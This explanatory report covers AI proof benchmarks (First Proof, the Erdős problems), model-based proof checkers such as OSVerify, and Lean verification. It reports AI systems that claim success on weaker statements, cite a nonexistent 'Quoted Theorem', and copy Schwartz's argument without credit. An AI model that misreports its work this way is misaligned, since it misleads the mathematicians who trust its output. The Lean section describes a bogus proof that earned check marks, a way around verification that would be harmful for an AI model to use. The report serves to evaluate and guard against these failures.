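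The organisers had the contributors try the problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.

Four systems took part:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem;
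- ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro but also called other models;
- the UCLA Moonshot Harness, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro;
- Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Wang (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that First Proof admitted only systems that relied on public models, which kept Aletheia out. First Proof ran each system on a separate cloud machine for up to 24 hours, without human input. Server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 answers.

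Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard in early June for two days of refereeing. They did not know which system had written which answer, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals. Each answer went to two or three referees, and the editors then gave it one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** an expert could correct the errors so reliably that nobody would need to check the corrections.
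- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the argument would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy cannot clearly be saved.

"Essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as passes. Referees were not to grade a correct and comprehensible answer below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was correct or easy to fix, though a journal might still have rejected the paper.

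The table gives the editors' decision on each answer and what the system spent on it.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor, $49 | minor, $189 | minor, $13 | reject, $142 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor, $86 | minor, $562 | minor, $12 | reject, $85 |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor, $712 | reject, $637 | reject, $16 | reject, $80 |
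| 4. Metric geometry | reject, $951 | reject, $208 | reject, $10 | reject, $79 |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | flawless, $313 | reject, $642 | reject, $11 | reject, $61 |
| 6. Lattice theory | no answer | flawless, $218 | flawless, $11 | reject, $72 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless, $44 | minor, $480 | flawless, $13 | minor, $115 |
| 8. Matroids | reject, $321 | major, $757 | reject, $14 | reject, $198 |
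| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor, $36 | minor, $516 | minor, $8 | reject, $81 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major, $673 | reject, $589 | major, $8 | reject, $100 |
| **Passes and total cost** | **6, $3,186** | **5, $4,799** | **5, $117** | **1, $1,014** |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed, five of them as essentially flawless. Three needed major revisions and the editors rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one answer that passed, although the one for problem 3 was only partial. That problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled some values of p, including a family that seemed to be new. The human authors also had only a partial answer, for p up to 10^-46.

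When the cost of failed attempts is included, each pass cost $23 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $531 with ProofCouncil and $960 with the UCLA harness. The UCLA harness passed no more problems than the model it was built on. The three problems ProofCouncil failed cost $1,945, more than half its total. Momus's results may understate its ability, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

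The referees seldom disagreed about whether an answer should pass. Only one of the 39 answers received votes both for and against passing, according to the table of recommendations in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The refereeing took a lot of expert time for papers of at most 12 pages. Thirty people worked for two days, or about one and a half person-days per answer. Researchers now also use the verdicts to test automatic checkers on First Proof answers, as in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026).

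### Which problems were hard for the systems

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether a system could solve it. The lattice problem came out of four or five months of work by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy on a larger conjecture, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that he had spent about two weeks on the metric geometry problem, at a third of his working time, and no system came close to solving it.

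Guth's problem concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never increase the area of a surface. The task was to prove that if such a map exists and the first box is much thinner than the second in its shortest direction, the first box must compensate by being large in one of two other ways. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951, more than any system's attempt at any other problem. It found some of Guth's ideas but not the newest one, and it reduced the problem to a complicated inequality without giving any reason to believe it.

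Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought that the subjects and proof methods of the unsolved problems were further from the published literature. She told reporters that these problems were not necessarily harder. According to Wang, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that the systems failed on some problems because they never found one clever idea that the human proof used, while on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details.

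The systems did more than copy. Problem 5 was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise, and an extremely sharp push wherever the temperature is zero, can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The three mathematicians who had solved it needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialities. ProofCouncil found a different proof that established a stronger result along the way, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

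### October 2026: separate marks and penalties

The problems in the third test had human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade answers from five systems, which First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists with the models they used:

| System | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
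| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose internals anyone can download | 0 |

The reviewers gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The organisers introduced negative marks so that systems would have a reason to stay silent when they had no proof. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. A system that has a probability p of being right can expect

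p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. A mathematician who has to read the output might prefer that to a system that always answers, though other systems did solve the problems that Siege left out.

GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, or about $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil got two more right but cost $1,888, which is an additional $926 for each extra correct answer. A harness can help, but MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, got three fewer right than the model alone. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its answers contained major errors.

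Marks for writing and citation were lower than those for correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. Seven of ProofCouncil's answers did, but a third of its answers received a negative average mark for exposition.

### Why the three tests cannot be pooled

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
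| Who ran the systems | the participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help during the run | not ruled out | none | none |
| Who judged the answers | anyone, in an online discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| What counted as solved | rough agreement | flawless or minor revisions | a correctness score of at least 0.5 |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | none | none | a negative mark |

A combined success rate for the 30 problems in the three tests would mean very little. The February counts come partly from the companies. In June, the organisers screened the problems against that spring's models, so the results may understate how often such models can prove an ordinary lemma. The October rules rewarded not answering, which can change what a system submits.

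Even June and October are hard to compare. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. This counts seven for ProofCouncil in June, although it had only six recorded passes and server errors prevented the other answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". A difference of two problems out of ten could easily come from the choice of problems. The improvement is probably real, though, because in October OpenAI's model also cost less than a third as much and the human proofs could be 50% longer.

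Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the June and October problems and report nine full solutions in each set. Models judged those proofs, so these results should stay separate from the expert referees' findings. The team also let the search continue on some problems that Ansatz had not solved within the time limit.

A score on First Proof does not predict success on open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems in October but only 3% of the problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős test, where the other four models solved none. The Erdős test required answers in Lean, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the difference between the problems.

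### Skipped steps

The June referees often found that an answer covered routine steps in great detail but the part that needed an idea only briefly. One answer to problem 9, for example, explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

Problem 8 asked whether a symmetry that reverses the order of certain parts of a matroid extends to a larger collection of geometric objects. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set the problem, had divided their proof into three steps. These were guessing that the answer was yes, constructing the extended symmetry, and checking that the construction always gives an object of the right kind. They predicted that an advanced system would have a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps but only a 40–50% chance of completing the check.

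No system passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. It relied on standard arguments that were not enough and cited several important but irrelevant books and papers. ProofCouncil cited the literature for a fact it needed, but one citation covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees suspected that the fact was true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and came away with some ideas for one.

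### Citations that do not contain the claim

In the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof easy. It attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such result. All three referees noticed, but they were experts in the field, and Guth himself had set the problem.

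A proof can also cite a real theorem but overstate it. In a problem about the random heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. Handling the exceptions was the main difficulty, which the answer itself called the "key point". The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

Systems built on the same model can share a mistake. In problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both relied on a pair of lemmas that were not in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would amount to an open conjecture.

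The task in problem 10 was to prove that certain algebras are "properly proximal". Momus invented its own definition of the term. It cited a paper that appeared before anyone had defined the term for algebras this general, and then worked with a condition unrelated to the real definition.

Pixton complained that an error could be on any line of a model's proof. But according to the June reports, the fatal gap in many of the rejected answers was at the most difficult step, often behind a citation or a phrase such as "standard arguments". A reader with an hour could start by looking up the source for the step that makes the problem easy. This will not catch every error, but it would have exposed the false quotation from Guth in minutes.

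### Borrowed arguments without credit

A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. In 2025, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For problem 2, he replaced the paper with triangles that may stretch, so that no system could simply quote his theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

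Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. The UCLA harness cited two much older papers but not his. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background to another part of the proof. The organisers wrote that a human who submitted work like this would be accused of plagiarism, but all three answers passed because the mathematics was right.

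Borrowing is harder to establish when an answer uses a known technique without copying any wording. Referees recognised a method from Dan Turetsky's work in answers to problem 1 that did not mention him. They thought it reasonably likely that the systems had drawn on his papers but could not be sure.

Missing or wrong references were the most common fault in the answers that passed, and the referees flagged them in at least 11 of the 17. A missing reference makes an argument harder to check because the reader cannot compare it with the original. Journals are still working out what credit AI-written papers should give their sources.

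### Wrong questions and unreadable answers

Some answers had little to do with the problem. The UCLA harness responded to Guth's question by proving a weaker theorem that followed from standard facts. Momus tried to prove false statements in problems 1 and 8. Its answer to problem 9 was labeled a partial solution at the start, but much of the rest read as if the solution were complete.

Correct proofs could be hard to read too. UCLA's answer to the topology problem used "admissible" throughout without defining it. None of the answers to problems 2 and 7 had figures, which mathematicians in those fields would expect. A referee wrote that ChatGPT's essentially flawless proof in lattice theory followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

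### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

In First Proof, experts have made sure that each question expresses what its author meant, and the answers are not in print. Nobody controls either when a model works on open problems, so people have to check both afterwards. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how many results these checks can rule out. In December 2025, a group led by Google DeepMind ran the agent Aletheia on 700 problems marked as open in the online Erdős database.

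| What remained | Number | Who did the filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Candidate proofs that looked correct | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Candidates that could be clearly graded | 200 | mathematicians |
| Correct proofs of some reading of the problem | 63 | mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | mathematicians |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 | mathematicians, by searching the literature |

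The verifier had accepted all 200 graded candidates, but 137 of them, more than two-thirds, were fundamentally wrong. Aletheia and other systems have surely improved since then, so this error rate is now mainly of historical interest.

The next two losses depend less on a model's ability to write proofs. Fifty of the 63 correct proofs answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. The wording in the database often allowed an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial. A stronger model might recognise the intended question more often, but somebody who knows the subject still has to confirm the reading.

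Eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found some of these solutions in existing papers and rediscovered others. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had remained "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. An answer produced this way would look much like those that worried the referees in problem 1.

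It can be harder to tell whether a proof is new than whether it is right. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". A favourable report on a proof may therefore not establish that it is new. In *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three reviews of one chapter approved the argument and its parameters, but novelty and attribution still needed a separate judgement.

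Mathematicians found five answers that seemed new, and graded 40 candidates for each one they found. A verifier that caught all the wrong proofs would have cut this to about 13, but mathematicians would still have had to settle questions of meaning and novelty by hand.

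## Checking proofs written in ordinary language with other models

In June, 30 experts spent two days refereeing 39 short answers, so anyone with hundreds of candidate proofs will want a model to read them first. When simply asked whether a proof is right, a strong model catches many errors. Its approval is weak evidence, though, because it misses some errors and tends to miss the same ones as other models. Checkers that first list possible errors and then examine each one separately do better, but they still accept many wrong proofs.

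### What a model finds when it referees a paper

Models were poor at finding errors in research papers in 2025. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested them on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error again.

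The best models now do much better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes a refereeing test called MathErrataBench. It uses 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. The team compiled a list of 717 known issues, mainly from corrections that the authors made in later versions. They include proof steps that do not follow, missing assumptions, and theorems that promise more than their proofs deliver, but not typos. Eleven models each read the papers and listed the issues they found, and another model compared their lists with the known ones. These are the five highest scorers:

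| Model | Known issues found | Serious issues found, out of 47 | Papers in which it found every known issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 45 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 39 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 38 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 37 | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 42 | 17% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the other three models ran at their maximum, so the table may understate how well those two can perform.

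An issue counts as serious if fully repairing it would require an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all of the serious issues, but it missed at least one known issue in more than half of the papers. It found every known issue and described each one correctly, including how serious it was, in only 12% of the papers. The average model found half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the surrounding text claimed too much.

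The test does not penalise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, against two to seven for the other models, which gave it more chances to match the list. Some of its extra reports may have been real errors that the authors never noticed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often such reports are right. Experts reviewed 316 mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). That checker looked for clear-cut mistakes in places such as formulas, calculations and tables, so the share of false alarms could well be higher for a difficult proof.

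A reader who knows the subject can dismiss a false alarm quickly, because a specific objection is easy to look into. A reply that the proof is fine gives the reader nothing specific to check. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) gives an example of a useful objection from algebraic topology. The author used ChatGPT to audit a proof, and it identified a problem in one theorem, where the argument passed from infinitely many coordinates to a finite approximation. It also suggested a repair, which the author checked, rewrote and put into the paper.

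### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A natural response to a clean report is to ask for more of them. Suppose that each of n checkers has a probability m of missing a particular error. If they miss it independently of one another, the probability that all of them do is

m^n.

With m = 1/2 and twelve checkers, this is 1 in 4,096, so twelve clean reports would be almost conclusive.

Models tend to miss the same errors, because an error that is hard for one model to find is usually hard for the rest. If the eleven models in MathErrataBench had missed errors independently, each at its own measured rate, we would expect fewer than one of the 717 issues to be missed by all eleven. In fact, all eleven missed the same 72, including one of the serious ones. These numbers support Idrissi's habit of taking models' objections seriously and giving much less weight to their agreement.

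Asking the same model again helps even less. Repetition gives a better estimate of how often that model would reject the proof, but it does not help the model check a step that is beyond its ability. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by a group at Stanford, measured this on answers to First Proof problems. With a limit on how many valid proofs the checker could reject, 16 votes from one model caught 35.6% of the invalid ones, and 64 votes caught the same share.

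Models have trouble judging whether a proof is right partly because they have to search the whole argument for anything suspicious and also decide whether what they find matters. They often fail to find an error that they can correct once someone tells them where it is. Long proofs make the search harder, since models tend to get worse at a task as the amount of text grows. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Gemini Deep Think, which in 2025 reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

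### How OSVerify looks for errors

The Stanford group built OSVerify, an open-source checker that separates finding a possible error from judging it. Two rates describe how well such a checker works: the true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid proofs it rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid proofs it rejects. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because if one candidate in a hundred is valid, a useless checker that rejects everything is still 99% accurate. Valid proofs of hard statements are rare, and rejecting one may lose a discovery, so the group limits the FNR and then tries to maximize the TNR.

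OSVerify works as follows:

1. **Split the proof.** A model chooses a sensible place to divide the proof in two, then divides each part again. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, two large parts and four smaller ones. It stops earlier if a part is too simple to divide.
2. **Propose errors.** For each piece, an agent called the proposer lists anything that might be wrong and explains how it could invalidate the proof. The proposer can read the whole proof but concentrates on one piece at a time. Its job is to miss as little as possible, so many of its suspicions will be unfounded.
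3. **Judge each error.** A second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the whole proof and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, where "substantial" means that it invalidates the proof. OSVerify repeats this 16 times for each suspected error and records how often the answer is "substantial".
4. **Accept or reject.** If that share reaches a chosen threshold for even one error, OSVerify rejects the proof. A higher threshold protects more valid proofs but also lets more invalid ones through.

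The validator's task is easier than refereeing the whole proof. When the group showed a model complete First Proof answers, the model ranked a random invalid answer as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time. When the group showed it one suspected error at a time, it ranked a random fatal error above a random harmless one 90% of the time.

All this takes more computing than asking a model a single question. On a set of competition proofs, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof, roughly half of them in the validator. Liu estimates that a run on a research paper takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of the weekly allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

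### Results on First Proof answers

The Stanford group tested OSVerify on 94 solutions to the February and June problems, 59 invalid and 35 valid. Most came from AI systems, and 17 came from people. The table shows how many invalid solutions each method rejected when its FNR could be at most 5%, which means it could reject at most one of the 35 valid solutions.

| Method | TNR |
|---|---|
| One model judges the whole proof once | 0% |
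| Sixteen votes on the whole proof | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 62.3% |

The single judge did notice some errors, but its score was zero because it rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs. Its verdict was a plain yes or no, with no threshold to adjust, so the only way to meet the limit was to pass every proof. When the group allowed an FNR of 10%, the single judge's TNR was 43.3%. Rejecting a proof if any of the 16 votes were against it also failed to meet the 5% limit, while rejecting it only if all 16 were against it gave a TNR of 29.8%.

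For the last row, the group trained the validator on suspected errors in other proofs, mostly from competitions. Suspected errors in valid proofs served as examples of harmless errors. For invalid proofs, a model with access to the correct solution judged each suspected error five times, and the group kept the error as an example of a fatal one only if the model judged it fatal at least three times. The gain from 58.0% to 62.3% came on the First Proof problems, none of which were in the training data.

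The group deliberately tested weak models because the newest ones might solve the test problems directly, whereas a checker is most useful on problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking. The figures in the table come from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the group repeated the comparison with GPT-5 mini. The table is therefore good evidence that splitting up the task helps, but it is little guide to how many errors OSVerify would catch with GPT-6 Astra.

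The percentages also slightly overstate performance, because the group chose each threshold using the same proofs it measured the results on. In a fairer test, on problems from the Putnam university competition, the group set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Sixteen-vote checking, with a threshold chosen the same way, rejected none of the invalid proofs.

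Even the human labels in such tests contain mistakes. In a collection of 200 competition solutions, experts had marked 42 as entirely correct. The group rechecked the collection and found that five of the 42 were wrong, including one that relied on a nonexistent theorem.

### How many proofs a person still has to read

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate proofs, 100 of them valid, and a checker has the best rates in the table (a TNR of 62.3% and an FNR of 5%).

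- Of the 100 valid proofs, 95 pass and 5 are lost.
- Of the 900 invalid proofs, 37.7% pass, which is about 339.

A person still has to read 95 + 339 = 434 proofs to find the 95 valid ones, or about 4.6 for each. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of proofs to read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Without a checker, the person would read ten proofs for each valid one. With 16-vote checking, they would read about seven. At the June referees' pace of about one and a half person-days per answer, 434 proofs would still take around 650 person-days.

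The result depends heavily on p. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were valid, the same checker would leave about 40 proofs to read for each valid one. A strict checker is therefore most valuable on the hardest problems, where valid proofs are rarest. In the original example, the TNR would have to rise to about 89% to leave two proofs to read for each valid one.

### Pseudo-formalisation

Lean can check a proof one step at a time because every lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it concludes. Pseudo-formalisation uses the same structure but keeps the mathematics in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It also records which modules depend on which others, and these dependencies can't form a loop, because the proof would then be circular.

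A model then checks each module separately. It takes the conclusions of earlier modules as given and checks whether the module's argument proves its conclusion from its assumptions. Another call to the model collects the objections, sets aside trivial ones according to the user's chosen strictness, and gives a verdict. The process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. More runs catch more real errors but also produce more false alarms.

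Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a faulty solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. One lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since {1, −2} contains no opposite pair but has one number of each sign. A reader could easily miss the difference in a continuous proof, but it became obvious once the later module had to be checked against the exact conclusion of the earlier one.

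They compared the method with a model that read the original proof, testing both on competition solutions, 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and 16 First Proof answers in which referees had marked 24 errors. On all three, pseudo-formalisation found more of the real errors for any given rate of false alarms. On competition solutions, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalisation raised fewer false alarms. On the research papers, which are longer, it also found clearly more errors. One would expect this if models miss errors partly because proofs are long, since the modules stay about the same size however long the proof is.

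The rewriting is the weak point, because a model may fill a gap or change a statement, and the checker would then approve an argument that is not in the paper. An optional step compares the two versions and corrects differences, but a model does that too. A correct module can also look wrong to a checker that cannot see the rest of the proof. OSVerify avoids this by always showing the checker the whole proof.

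The two methods work well together. The Stanford group used pseudo-formalisation to flag possible errors in competition solutions and OSVerify's validator to judge whether those errors were real. The combination caught 92.6% of the invalid proofs without rejecting any valid ones. Pseudo-formalisation alone, with repeated votes, could avoid rejecting valid proofs only by accepting every proof.

### Errors that earlier checks missed

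The Manin constant is a whole number that relates two natural ways of setting a scale on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve central to number theory. Manin conjectured in 1971 that the constant is always 1 or −1 for the standard choice of curve. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On the Manin Constant*, proved this with heavy use of AI and kept a record of what went wrong.

The first problem was that the models proved the wrong statement. Ping Nie, who had not studied number theory before, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture, and the models reported success. The three mathematicians found that the argument showed only that the constant divides another number, a much weaker result.

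Once they had a proof of the full conjecture, Zhuoni Chi ran twelve separate checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. None reported a mistake. Shurui Liu then ran OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and it found a false claim in the draft, that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rationals. The error affected three places but was not fatal, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found no other errors.

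Chi and colleagues confirmed the error themselves, and Liu also helped to develop OSVerify. The false claim is easy to check, though, so there is little reason to doubt that the error was real. It is harder to say why the twelve checks missed it. An older model found it, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the strength of the model, but this is one error in one paper, and OSVerify may also have used more computation.

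A stricter referee can also help while an agent is searching for a proof. Liu replaced the usual referee in Rethlas's generate-verify loop with OSVerify and gave the system only the statement of the Manin conjecture. It found essentially the same proof. The system also proved three open statements in the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that links number theory with other fields, and human experts confirmed those proofs.

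The errors in the second case were worse. Q. Tang used AI to write a proof that the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, two sets of building blocks from different parts of geometry, are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. Liu, who reports the case, doesn't name any outside expert who confirmed either error or say how Tang dealt with the second. This case is therefore weaker evidence than the Manin case.

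The third case involves eleven preprints that OpenAI released as part of its large October collection. Each claimed progress on a central problem, such as the four-dimensional Kakeya problem or a question about distances between points in the plane. OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mathematical mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that human experts, whom it does not name, confirmed them. The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision, but a mathematician who reused one of the faulty steps could have carried the error into new work.

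These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that several rounds of ordinary checking miss, but not how often it does so. Its developers chose which cases to report and did not say how many of its objections to the eleven papers were dismissed by the experts.

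## How a written proof is translated into Lean and checked

Even a good language model sometimes approves a wrong proof when it is used as a checker. Lean's kernel does not accept a proof with a gap, but somebody has to translate the proof into Lean first. Until recently only experts could do this, and a major theorem could take them years. In May 2026, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said there was "only a handful of problems you can formalize" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Three months later, Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

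### A small theorem in Lean

This Lean 4 code states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨k + m, ?_⟩
  omega
```

- `theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)` names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b.
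- `(ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)` is the assumption that a is even: there is some k with a = 2k. The label `ha` lets the proof refer to it. The next line assumes the same about b.
- `∃ n, a + b = 2 * n` is the conclusion, and the proof starts after `:= by`.
- `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` takes a number k from the assumption `ha` and calls the equation a = 2k `hk`. The next line does the same for b and m.
- `refine ⟨k + m, ?_⟩` proposes k + m as the number n. The `?_` stands for what remains to be shown, that a + b = 2(k + m).
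- `omega` is a tactic, a program that searches for part of a proof. This one handles simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers.

If the proof had used k + m + 1 instead, `omega` would fail and Lean would report an error at that line. Agents use these error messages to repair their proofs.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Tactics build this object, called a proof term, and the kernel checks that its type matches the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, points out that because of this check, nobody has to trust the tactics.

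### What to inspect before trusting a certificate

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unfinished proofs. If someone replaces `omega` with `sorry`, Lean gives a warning but lets other proofs use the theorem as if it were proved. This lets people and agents work on one part of a long project before another is ready. The placeholder relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which yields a proof of any statement.

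Users can also declare axioms of their own, and a theorem that depends on them is only as reliable as they are. The command `#print axioms sum_of_evens` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other results. Three are standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: when Lean groups objects by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.

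Any other name on the list needs an explanation.

Lean's editor also puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the mark appears even if an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) got the check marks for a bogus proof of a few lines. It had found a string operation for which, on the same input, Lean's logical definition and its compiled code disagreed, with one giving an empty string and the other the whole original string. Combining the two results gave a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that trusts compiled code, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom the option adds. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five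 days.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and suggests checking them with a program called comparator. A person writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then builds the AI's code in an isolated environment and checks that the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. A stricter setting runs several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is less likely to let an invalid proof through.

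A person still has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, but this can be a small job even for a large proof. When a human team formalised Carleson's theorem, a famous result about Fourier series, they put everything needed to state their main results into one file of 170 lines, less than 1% of the project (*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, 2026).

### From a paper to Lean code

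Theo, an agent from a group mainly at the University of Maryland, takes a paper as LaTeX and PDF and returns Lean code. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, describe how a main agent hands out the work:

1. An agent finds the paper's main theorem and collects the definitions and assumptions it depends on.
2. Another agent works out which of these concepts Mathlib lacks and puts them in order, so that each one comes after the concepts it uses.
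3. For each missing concept, an agent lists some well-known facts about it. Several agents then write a Lean definition independently and try to prove those facts.
4. Theo ranks the definitions by how many of the facts the agents proved, whether the definition matches the paper, and how short the code is. If none is good enough, it starts more attempts.
5. An agent translates the main theorem using the accepted definitions.
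6. Other agents write out the paper's proof in more detail, look for gaps in it, split it into lemmas and translate the lemmas' statements, with `sorry` for each proof.
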